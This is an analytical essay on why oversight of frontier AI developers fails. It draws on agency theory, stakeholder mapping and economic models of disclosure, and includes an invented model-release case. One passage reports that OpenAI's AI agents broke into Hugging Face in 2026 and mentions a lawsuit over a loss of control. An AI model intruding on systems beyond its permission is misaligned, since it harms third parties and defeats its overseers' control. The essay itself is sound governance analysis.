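# How control of information and stakeholders' incentives explain oversight failure at AI developers

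## What oversight failure is, and the explanation offered for it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many of their decisions about a new model depend on judgements about safety, including whether to continue training it, let staff use it, or sell it to the public, and with which safeguards. Oversight is the power and practice of checking, changing or stopping those decisions, from inside or outside the company. An oversight failure occurs when a body responsible for checking a safety decision does not examine it, examines it too late, or cannot change it.

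This definition leaves out some bad outcomes. Suppose a board sees the test results in time, understands them, has the power to block a release and approves it anyway. If the model then does harm, the board judged badly, but oversight took place. A release that nobody checked is an oversight failure even if, by luck, it hurt no one.

Writing on organisations often stresses that overseers need the power to act as well as to check. Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that organisations whose decision makers do not bear the main financial consequences of their decisions survive partly by separating the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who ratify and monitor them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) similarly holds that a person supervising an AI system is not an effective overseer if they can only watch or if their stop button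 does nothing.

Many of these decisions now depend on documents that the developers write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. Typically, it says that if tests show a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, for example, the company will tighten security and monitoring. A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. A system card published at release therefore comes out after internal deployment has begun. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks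 in 2025. It found few outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

### Who oversees a frontier developer

The overseers closest to a developer are its own employees, and some developers have internal panels that review new systems. In Bengio and colleagues' summary of the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework, the level of sign-off depends on a model's risk score. Engineers document the results for low-scoring models themselves, a business unit leader must approve a model with the second-highest score, and an independent committee must approve one with the highest.

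Directors have more power, because they can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Employees and investors had no formal say in the dismissal, but they were stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect a developer's decisions or is affected by them.

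Investors can also oversee a company by voting, when their votes can change the outcome. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 under an arrangement that leaves its founders with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so the other shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. An independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors.

Outside evaluators test models or inspect safeguards by agreement with the developer. In November 2026, OpenAI signed such agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Governments legislate, run their own tests and go to court. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to disclose some information to people outside the group that holds it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the agreements, over incidents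 that the state's attorney general described as a loss of control.

The people overseeing an AI developer rarely have both information about it and power over it. An evaluator who finds a fault has no vote on the release, and shareholders with voting rights see mostly what the company publishes.

### Principals and agents

Economists have a general theory of people who depend on others who know more than they do. In 1973, Stephen Ross described an agency relationship as one in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal in some range of decisions. For example, a landowner (the principal) might hire a builder (the agent) to put up a house because the builder knows more about building.

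The builder's knowledge can hurt the owner in two ways, which Arrow (1984) called hidden information and hidden action in *The Economics of Agency*. Hidden information is what the builder knows beforehand and the owner does not. For example, he knows from earlier jobs on the street that the ground is wet and that a cheap foundation will crack. The owner could watch him lay the foundation and still not know whether it was the right one. Hidden action is what the builder does out of the owner's sight, such as mixing the concrete thin and covering it over.

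Hidden action matters mainly because results do not reveal it. In Arrow's set-up, the agent chooses an action *a*, and the outcome *x* depends on both *a* and chance. The principal sees only *x*, so the fee he sets in advance, *s(x)*, can depend only on *x*. For example, a wall may crack because the concrete was thin or because the winter was hard, so the owner cannot infer from the crack that the concrete was thin.

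With safety work the inference is weaker still, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's risk of a serious accident in a given year is 1% if it tests carefully and 5% if it tests carelessly. An outsider who starts at even odds and then sees a year without an accident should raise the probability that the testing was careful from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%. Because an accident-free year is such weak evidence, the outsider has to see the testing itself to learn how careful it was.

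Hidden information creates a different problem, because the agent may lose by revealing it. One of Arrow's examples is a planned economy in which each factory knows how much it could produce and the central planners do not. Managers who reveal their full capacity can expect harder targets, so they have a reason to understate it. A developer that tests its own model against its own safety framework is in a somewhat similar position, since a finding of dangerous capability can bring costly safeguards or a delay. The parallel is far from perfect, because developers also like to advertise what their models can do.

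Principals can pay for results, watch more closely or threaten dismissal, and all of this costs something. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) called the costs of the relationship between principals and agents "agency costs" and asked who bears them.

A frontier developer contains a chain of principals and agents. The researcher who runs a test works for a team leader, the team leader for the chief executive, the chief executive for the board, and the board for the shareholders. The chief executive is both an agent to the board and a principal to the staff, and depends on the staff for most of the information that later reaches the board. Escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it, has to succeed at every link. If four people each pass a warning on with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it reaches the end of the chain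 with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A warning can be lost without anyone being dishonest, because each person may sincerely think the matter too small to pass on.

The language of agency fits less well outside the company. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American statement of agency law, under which both sides consent and the agent works subject to the principal's control. The public never agreed to have OpenAI act for it. Arrow used the term more broadly than the law does. He conceded that it may seem odd to call a careless driver the agent of the person he hits, but did so because the victim cannot observe the driver's care. On similar grounds, he treated a polluter as the agent of society. Arrow's use of the term seems right as far as information goes, but the remedies carry over less well, since a board can dismiss its chief executive while the public has no contract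 with a developer that it could end.

### Four conditions for a check

From this comes an explanation of why oversight fails. For a safety decision to get a real check, four things have to be true:

1. Someone has the evidence.
2. The evidence reaches a person able to act on it.
3. That person can verify it, by means that do not depend on the word of whoever supplied it.
4. That person gains by acting.

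In this strict form, oversight fails if any one condition is missing. Suppose a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network. If nobody at the company tests for that skill, there is no finding to report. If a tester finds it but her manager leaves it out of the summary, the people who could delay the release never consider it. If the summary tells the directors that safeguards block the skill, but they can check this only by asking the team that built the safeguards, their approval rests on that team's description. If the directors could test the safeguards themselves but would lose their seats over a month's delay, they will probably let the release go ahead.

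Other industries have had failures of these kinds. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) recall in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that tobacco companies had data on the harm their products did and concealed it for about fifty years. Several conditions failed together at the energy company Enron, where the outside auditors failed to uncover and report fraud. The auditors were not independent of the management, had incentives not to criticise it, and worked to formulaic standards.

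Oversight of AI developers can fail at verification even when outsiders are given access. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let in three outside researchers to investigate, but they lacked the time and tools to check the evidence properly. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

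The explanation is mainly about whether evidence reaches people who can act on it, whether those people can verify it, and how incentives affect all four conditions. Incentives affect even whether the evidence exists, because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, a developer may have reasons to stay unaware of a problem. They also affect whether anyone passes the evidence on, which is the subject of formal models of disclosure. They affect verification too, since the party being examined often decides how much the examiner may see.

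Sterz and colleagues have their own list of conditions for a person who supervises a machine: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation and about what would help), self-control, and fitting intentions. Their list largely overlaps with the explanation's four conditions but differs on motive. Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to want to reduce the risk, whereas the explanation requires that she gain by reducing it. Some people, such as whistleblowers, do act on a safety concern at their own cost, so the condition about gain is false as a rule about every individual. It is more plausible as a claim about what to expect from many people over many decisions.

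Counting a clear conscience or the respect of colleagues as a gain would save the strict rule only by making it explain nothing, since any act would then prove that the actor gained by it. Arrow thought that professional ethics and reputation were real rewards that the models of his day left out. To use them in an explanation, one has to measure them separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain, as one can with pay, shareholdings or protection from dismissal.

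Information explains only part of oversight failure. Anderljung and colleagues call reliable information nearly necessary for good governance but far from sufficient. This leaves room for the rival explanations, which are lack of authority, lack of expertise, competition and scientific ignorance.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows something relevant that another does not. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from scientific ignorance, arguing that even if researchers closed the gaps in the science, developers would still hold critical information that outsiders lack. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than anything the public can use, so an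 outside researcher may be studying a weaker system than the company's most capable one. Companies also do not publish full information about how they manage risk, which makes it harder to trace a harm to a particular design choice and to determine who is liable.

Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering training data prevented models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. An auditor who does not know what a model's training data contained cannot tell whether the developer filtered it in this way.

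Outsiders can't easily produce the evidence themselves, either. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In most sciences, researchers who doubt a result can repeat the experiment, but hardly anyone can afford to do that here. Developers therefore have information ownership in the practical sense that they hold the evidence and decide who else sees it, though this is not a legal property right.

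Developers have good reasons for some of their secrecy. Bengio and colleagues cite protecting intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security. Anderljung and colleagues add that details of a model's size or training methods can help a malicious actor build a similar one, and that wider access makes the model more likely to be leaked or stolen. Secrecy can also hide bad practices, and Bengio and colleagues give the example of training on copyrighted or unlicensed material.

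It is hard for outsiders to tell good reasons for withholding information from bad ones. Mother Jones reported that Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets the company withhold information on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection" and choose which staff the assessors may interview. Bengio and colleagues list security and intellectual property as legitimate grounds. But OpenAI decides when the grounds apply, and nobody can confirm that a document was too dangerous to share, rather than merely embarrassing, without reading it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. The agreement partly guards against unjustified redactions. Terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds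 Good Evaluators* bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and let Apollo explain in its published reports how redactions affect its conclusions.

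## Mapping who knows what and who wants what

Stakeholder analysis is a procedure for working out whose interests bear on a decision. The analyst lists the people and organisations involved, records what each wants and can do, ranks them, and decides whom to consult, persuade or resist. Managers mostly use it to get their own plans accepted. If the analyst also records what each actor knows and compares it with what that actor can stop, the analysis can show where a safety check is likely to fail.

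The idea became popular through R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984), which defined a stakeholder as any person or group that affects, or is affected by, an organisation's pursuit of its objectives. This covers a frontier developer's chief executive, and also a patient whose hospital records leak after someone misuses the developer's model. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) contrasts this with a narrow definition, which counts only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. The narrow definition includes investors but excludes the patient. *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques* (Bryson, 2004), a guide for public managers, favours a wide definition because it keeps people with little power in view. A safety analysis needs the wide definition for the same reason, because the people an accident would hurt often have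 no power over the company.

There is some evidence that ignoring stakeholders contributes to failed decisions. Bryson cites a study by Paul Nutt of 400 strategic decisions, half of which failed, meaning that they were never implemented, were only partly implemented, or produced poor results. Nutt attributed the failures largely to decision makers neglecting the interests of key stakeholders and the information those stakeholders held. A formal stakeholder analysis might not have prevented these failures, and Bryson presents the benefit of such analyses only as a hypothesis.

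### Ranking the actors

The best-known ranking tool is the power-interest grid, a four-cell square with an actor's power to affect the outcome on one axis and its interest in the outcome on the other. The Open University's *Power versus interest*, part of a free course on IT systems, also calls the grid Mendelow's matrix. In Bryson's instructions, a planning group writes each stakeholder's name on a sticky label, a facilitator places the labels on four flip-chart sheets taped to a wall, and the group moves them until everyone is satisfied.

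Actors with both power and interest are "players", and those with interest but little power are "subjects". "Context setters" have power but little direct interest, and the "crowd" has little of either. The University of Birmingham's *Power-Interest Grid* recommends engaging players closely, keeping context setters satisfied, keeping subjects informed, and spending minimal effort on monitoring the crowd.

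How an actor is classified depends partly on what "interest" means. Bryson means interest in the political sense, not curiosity. ODI's *Stakeholder analysis*, a planning guide from a development think tank, includes how much a change is likely to affect the actor. People who have never heard of a new AI model but could suffer from its misuse belong to the crowd if interest means active concern, and to the subjects if it means exposure.

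*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) ranks stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency. Stakeholders have power if they can bring about the outcome they want. A claim is legitimate if people generally regard it as proper, and urgent if it is critical and cannot wait. The paper predicts that salience, the priority managers give to a stakeholder's claims, will be low for a stakeholder with one of these attributes, moderate with two and high with all three.

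Suppose a tester at a developer finds a dangerous flaw and asks for a delay. Her claim is legitimate and urgent, but she has no power over the release, so the theory predicts moderate salience. A cloud company that threatens to cut off computing over an unpaid bill has power as well as a legitimate and urgent claim, so the theory predicts that managers will give it more attention. The theory doesn't address whom managers ought to heed.

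### What to add for safety decisions

Neither tool records what an actor knows. On the grid, a developer's evaluation staff are subjects, so the standard advice is to keep them informed, even though they ran the tests and managers depend on them for information. Directors count as players whether or not they have seen any test results. Bryson recommends involving people who hold information that the planners cannot get otherwise. In his procedure, that information is a reason to invite someone to the meeting, but the grid has no place to record it.

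Studying oversight requires separating information from power. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes expertise among the resources through which people exercise power. Under that approach, a tester who knows about a flaw but cannot stop the release and a director who can stop it but does not know about the flaw would both count as having some power, which would hide the difference between them.

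Four additional columns keep them apart:

- What the actor knows, and when. A finding that reaches the board after the release can no longer prevent it.
- Whether the actor can verify it.
- What the actor gains or loses by passing it on.
- Which decision the actor can stop. General power is too coarse a measure here, because a company that could cut off a developer's computing may still have no say over a release date.

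The table still includes the usual column for what each actor wants, because an actor who could stop a dangerous release may not want to.

### A worked example: releasing a new model

The following case is invented for illustration. A developer starts testing a new model on day 1 and plans to release it on day 30. Its staff use the model for their work from the start. On day 5 the evaluation staff find that the model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network. Engineers add a safeguard, and on day 12 the evaluation staff find that it fails in 4 out of 100 attempts. Repeating the tests takes seven days.

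*Illustration: who knows what, and who can stop what, in an invented model release*

| Actor, and place on the grid | Wants | Knows, and when | Can verify it? | Gains or loses by passing it on | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff (subjects) | Sound tests, a good career | Full results, days 5 and 12 | Yes, by repeating the tests | Professional respect, or blame for a delay | Nothing |
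| Product head (player) | Release on day 30 | Summary of the results, day 13 | Partly, by questioning the staff | Risks the launch date | Nothing alone, but can propose a delay |
| Chief executive (player) | Revenue, a lead over rivals, no scandal | Summary and staff briefing, day 15 | Partly, by ordering more tests | Shares the responsibility, but may lose the launch date | Release and internal use |
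| Board's safety committee (player) | A safe release, a successful company | One slide, day 25 | No, it has no testers | Outside the company, may harm the firm it directs | Release |
| Outside evaluator (subject) | Accurate findings, more contracts | Results of its own tests, day 22 | Yes for its own tests, no for the company's | Reputation, or loss of the next contract | Nothing |
| Cloud partner and investor (player) | Computing sales, a return on its shares | Launch plan and sales forecast, day 28 | No | May lower the value of its shares | Supply of computing, within its contract |
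| Regulator (context setter) | Compliance, no accidents | Documents the law requires, day 30 | No, it has no copy of the model | Warns others, but risks a public mistake | Sales after release, if the law allows |
| Business customers (subjects) | A reliable product | System card and sales material, day 30 | Only how it works in their own products | Warns other buyers, but may embarrass themselves | Their own purchases |
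| The public (crowd) | Useful services, no harm | System card and press reports, day 30 | No | Little either way | Nothing directly |

The table shows that the evaluation staff have full results by day 12 but cannot stop the release. The safety committee can stop it, but learns of the results on day 25, from a slide stating that the safeguard blocks 96% of attempts. The slide is accurate but misleading, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. The evaluation staff would probably have pointed this out if they had been in the room.

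If the directors do have doubts, they have five days left and the tests take seven, so they would have to delay the release to find out whether a delay was justified.

Only the chief executive both receives a fairly early account of the results and has power over the release and internal use. She also answers for the revenue that a delay would cost. In this example, the check on the release therefore depends on the person whose decision it should constrain.

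The table can also help compare remedies. Suppose the outside evaluator's contract requires it to send its report to the company's management, and the developer changes the contract so that the report goes straight to the committee on day 22. The committee would then have a second source that does not depend on the company's staff, and eight days to order a repeat of the tests. The evaluator would still have no power to stop anything, and the directors might still prefer to release on time, but two of the committee's entries in the table would have improved.

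Many of the entries under verification are "no", which is close to how *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the industry. The paper argues that checking the safety of frontier systems falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire, and warns that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators seeing it. In the example, the regulator learns of the hospital finding a month after the staff began using the model, and nobody outside the company can stop that use.

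The entries for gains and losses are more open to dispute. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety records protect a responsible developer against lawsuits. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut on nuclear operators, in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. If the same holds for AI, the chief executive has something to gain by giving the board the test results in writing. But if the company released the model anyway and a hospital came to harm, the same document would prove that she had known about the results.

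Business customers seem to have more influence than their place near the bottom of the table suggests. Hopkins and colleagues note that large customers can sway the companies that supply models, but often see little of what goes on inside those companies. A hospital group with a big contract might well get the release postponed if it knew what the testers knew on day 12, but it doesn't find out until day 30.

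For the public, Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation in AI as a ladder. People first have to be informed, which includes understanding enough to make a decision. Only then can they give real consent, and only after that can they shape what happens. The study focuses on "secondary stakeholders", who influence AI systems and feel their effects without a direct contract with them. It draws on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about such relationships, which is too few to show how common an experience is. The ladder explains why a system card published on the day of release gives the public so little. Most readers lack the technical knowledge to judge it, and the company has already made the decision.

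### Two studies from 2025

Hopkins and colleagues recently used stakeholder analysis to map AI supply chains, the networks of firms through which one company's model ends up inside another company's product. They sorted the participants into six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, firms that deal with users, and the users themselves. They left out regulators because, they argued, regulators stand outside the chain and have so far done little to shape it. They used two attributes from Mitchell and colleagues' theory, power and urgency, but set aside legitimacy because AI supply chains are too new to have settled standards of legitimacy.

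Their main example is set in a hypothetical hospital. A company updates a program that turns doctors' speech into text, and the new version is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter patients' records. Another company's model uses those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its estimates get worse. Several hospitals stop using the sepsis model. The speech company may not know that it caused any of this, and the sepsis company may not know that the speech company exists.

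Hopkins and colleagues then considered who could fix the fault under different market structures. If all the companies are separate and compete, a hospital can easily switch to another sepsis model, but the new one may rely on the same faulty transcripts. If one firm supplies all the models and an independent company runs the patient records platform, that company can see both the changes to the models and their effects on patients, so it can detect the fault but may be unable to fix it. If a single firm owns both the models and the records platform, it can trace and repair the fault, but it has little incentive to admit the fault or pay compensation, and hospitals cannot inspect its systems.

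The single-owner case is a warning for readers of tables like the one above. The owner has both the knowledge and the power to act, but patients may still wait a long time for a repair because the owner gains little by hurrying. The study is an argument based on published scholarship and company information, with no interviews or surveys, so it shows how information can go missing in a supply chain but not how often it does.

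For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International, to find out why these organisations recommend involving stakeholders. The reasons included giving affected people a say, anticipating risks and allowing public scrutiny. Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about specific systems they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

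The companies mostly involved people who mattered to sales. Of the respondents, 58% had involved typical users. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public, and 32% said it affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. When asked who decided which stakeholders to involve, 44% named the development team, 35% top executives, 35% the legal department and 14% someone responsible for ethics. Outsiders usually came in to try a prototype or test how easy the product was to use, after the company had decided what the system was for.

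Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether companies were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. This result is weaker evidence than the percentages, because only about five of the 130 respondents had involved the public, and a statistical test is unlikely to detect a pattern among so few.

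The sample has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited 99 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They could not filter for AI practitioners directly there, so they relied on screening questions. Most participants were men based in the UK. Kallina and colleagues suspect that the study attracted people already interested in involving stakeholders, in which case ordinary practice may be worse than the figures suggest. Because the survey covered many industries, it provides little evidence about frontier developers. It still gives reason to doubt that a company's own list of stakeholders would include everyone its product could harm.

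### Limits of the method

A stakeholder table can quickly go out of date. Anyone mapping OpenAI on the day its board dismissed Sam Altman would have listed the employees as unable to stop anything, but within days their revolt helped bring him back. Bryson advises planners to revise their plans for involving stakeholders as a project unfolds. For a model release, this could mean updating the table whenever a test result comes in or the launch date moves.

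The analyst also chooses the rows, and Bryson calls the choice of key stakeholders inherently political. Hopkins and colleagues left out regulators. The table above leaves out insurers, the developer's security team and rival developers. A rival about to release a similar model would give the chief executive more to lose from a delay. Each row also treats a group as one person. A safety committee of five may include one director who insists on seeing the full test results, and she could affect oversight more than anything listed in the committee's row.

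Interests are harder to establish than powers. An analyst can often look up an actor's powers in a contract or a statute, but cannot directly observe what the actor wants. Even in Kallina and colleagues' interviews, employees were describing their managers' motives. Terms set before the decision are better evidence, such as how the product head's bonus depends on the launch date or who decides whether to renew the outside evaluator's contract. Working backwards from behaviour is less reliable, because an analyst who explains every silent evaluator by fear for its contract and every outspoken one by care for its reputation can fill in the column for gains and losses after any outcome without having been able to predict it.

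## Why informed parties withhold or distort what they know

Economists have modelled how people with private information tend to behave when their pay, the law and their audience are set in advance. Four of their results bear on safety evidence. They concern how bonuses affect the search for faults, when companies publish what they find, how a duty to disclose affects testing, and how much an unverifiable report can convey. The models treat people as calculating and mostly selfish. The figures in the examples below are invented.

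### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

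An engineer at a frontier developer may have to both ship new features and look for faults in them. Her manager can see whether a feature shipped, but not how hard she looked for faults, which is an example of what Arrow called hidden action.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result rests on four assumptions:

- The agent decides how to divide her time, and an hour costs her the same effort whichever task she spends it on.
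- She will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as the principal asks.
- The principal can pay a bonus only for the measured task.
- The unmeasured task is essential, so the work is worth nothing to the principal if she neglects it completely.

Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus. Suppose the engineer will work 40 hours a week without a bonus, and the value of her work is her shipping hours multiplied by her fault-finding hours. With a fixed wage, the manager asks her for 20 hours of each, and the value is 20 × 20 = 400. If he adds even a small bonus for shipping, an hour of shipping pays more than an equally tiring hour of fault-finding, so she spends all her time on shipping. Even if she works 50 hours because of the bonus, the value is 50 × 0 = 0.

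Few real engineers would switch so completely. In a milder version, each $1,000 of monthly bonus leads an engineer to spend four more hours a week on shipping and two fewer on fault-finding.

*Illustration: a bonus for shipping, and what happens to fault-finding*

| Monthly bonus | Weekly hours of shipping | Weekly hours of fault-finding | Value of the work, before paying the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
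| None | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $2,000 | 28 | 16 | 448 |
| $4,000 | 36 | 12 | 432 |
| $6,000 | 44 | 8 | 352 |
| $10,000 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Fault-finding falls with every increase in the bonus. A small bonus still raises the value of the work because the engineer works longer, but a large one destroys that value. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that, in general, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the case for bonuses on other tasks that compete with it for the agent's time.

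They used this to explain why contracts for remodelling a home rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder who hurries cannot easily cut corners unnoticed. By the same reasoning, a bonus for meeting a launch date does less damage at an AI developer that can check its own safety work well.

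The theory has some support from other industries. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics firms, which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives. This fits the theory's prediction that employees will have weaker incentives than contractors when their work is hard to measure. The finding is only indirect evidence about safety staff.

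Besides weakening the bonus, a company can split the job, paying one person a bonus for the measurable work and another a fixed wage for the unmeasurable work. A developer with a separate evaluation team has done something like this. The split protects the search for faults, but the people who find them don't decide on the release. In the invented example described earlier, the evaluation staff had full results by day 12 but could not stop the release. Paying them a fixed wage would not have made the product head more willing to hear about a fault.

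### Silence as bad news

A company that finds a fault must decide whether to tell anyone outside. Two papers from 1981 suggest that it will often disclose the fault even if no law requires it. One is Sanford Grossman's paper on warranties and the disclosure of product quality. In the other, *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can show or hide any of several pieces of data about his product but cannot falsify them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him. Milgrom suggested that similar games could describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

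Suppose that the safety of a developer's model is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and that outsiders value the model at their best estimate of its safety. If no developer published anything, outsiders would value every model at the average, 0.5. Developers with models above 0.5 would then gain by publishing their results. The remaining silent developers would have models between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders would lower their estimate for those models to 0.25. Developers with models above 0.25 would then publish too, and the estimate would fall to 0.125. This continues until only a developer whose model has a safety of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom used the term "extreme skepticism" for the outsiders' assumption that anyone who withholds information has something very bad to hide.

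Unravelling, in which developers disclose because outsiders would treat silence as bad news, requires that disclosure costs nothing, that outsiders can verify what a developer publishes, and that they know it has evidence to publish. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers an explanation for why managers are reluctant to release information that is not a trade secret, such as forecasts of annual earnings. In the model, a firm may have no evidence, and it cannot prove that it has none. A firm with a bad result can therefore stay silent and pass for one that never obtained a result.

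It is possible to calculate how many developers would hide their results. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, gives the general equation. For safety spread evenly between 0 and 1, the steps are:

1. Let *p* be the probability that a developer has evidence, and *t* the value that outsiders put on a silent developer's model. A developer with evidence publishes if its model's safety is above *t* and stays silent if it is below.
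2. Developers without evidence make up a share 1 − *p* of all developers, and their average safety is 0.5. Developers who hide a result make up a share *pt*, and their average safety is *t*/2.
3. Outsiders value silence correctly on average, so *t* equals the average safety of everyone who is silent: *t* = [(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].
4. Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0.
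5. The positive solution is *t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

If half of developers have evidence (*p* = 0.5), *t* is about 0.41, so about 41% of those with evidence hide it. If 90% have evidence, *t* falls to about 0.24. Fewer developers are then silent, but the share of silent developers that are hiding something rises from about 29% to about 68%. Outsiders still can't tell which ones. At *p* = 0.9, a developer that hides a result of 0.05 gets a valuation of 0.24, the same as an honest developer that has not run the test.

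When a system card omits a test of hacking skills, outsiders can't tell whether the developer didn't run the test or disliked the result. If developers had to announce their tests before running them, outsiders would know when to expect a result, which amounts to raising *p*. At *p* = 0.99, only developers with results below about 0.09 would withhold them.

A company may also stay silent because publishing is costly, even if everyone knows it has the evidence. The cost may be the price of an audit or the value of the information to competitors. Smith traces this explanation to papers by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose publication costs a developer 0.1 on the same scale. A developer at the threshold *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent when *t* − 0.1 equals the value of silence, which is *t*/2. This gives *t* = 0.2, so every developer below 0.2 stays silent.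 Smith considers costs the more likely explanation when managers clearly have the information, as when companies redact contracts they must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Publishing details about AI safety can harm the public as well as the developer, because some of those details would help attackers. Full public disclosure would therefore not be a good outcome. Developers could avoid much of this harm by showing the details to a regulator or an outside evaluator in confidence.

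Unravelling also depends on outsiders being suspicious of silence, and most buyers of a chatbot subscription probably aren't. A regulator can adopt suspicion as a rule. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Companies already write them in aviation and nuclear power. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. A developer with no evidence then does no better than one that hides a bad result, which removes the advantage of silence in Dye's model.

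The rule only works if reviewers can recognise a bad argument. Buhl and colleagues note that critics say safety cases give false assurance, because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. They found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A law could require companies to disclose bad results they would otherwise hide, but a company that has not tested its product has nothing to disclose. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, 1985) and *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Steven Shavell, 1994) examine how such a duty affects the decision to gather information.

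Suppose a new model is equally likely to be worth 80 or 20, and a test that costs 10 would reveal which. If the law requires developers to disclose test results, a developer that tests will get 50 on average, or 40 after paying for the test. If it doesn't test, outsiders know it isn't hiding a result, so they value the model at the average, 50. The developer is better off not testing, as long as the test costs it anything.

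Without the duty, the developer can publish a result of 80 and hide a result of 20. If outsiders still valued a silent developer's model at 50, testing would bring in 80 half the time and 50 half the time, or 65 on average. After paying for the test, the developer would have 55, more than the 50 it would get without testing, so developers would test. Outsiders would then infer that a silent developer was hiding a result of 20 and value its model at 20. Testing would now yield 40 on average after costs, and not testing would yield 20, so all developers would test and outsiders would learn what each model was worth.

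In this example, the disclosure law leaves outsiders knowing less than they would without it. The developer also prefers the law, because it ends up with 50 under the duty to disclose and 40 otherwise. A company's support for a disclosure law is therefore weak evidence that the law will reveal much. The comparison depends on the price of the test, because developers would not test under either rule if it cost more than 30.

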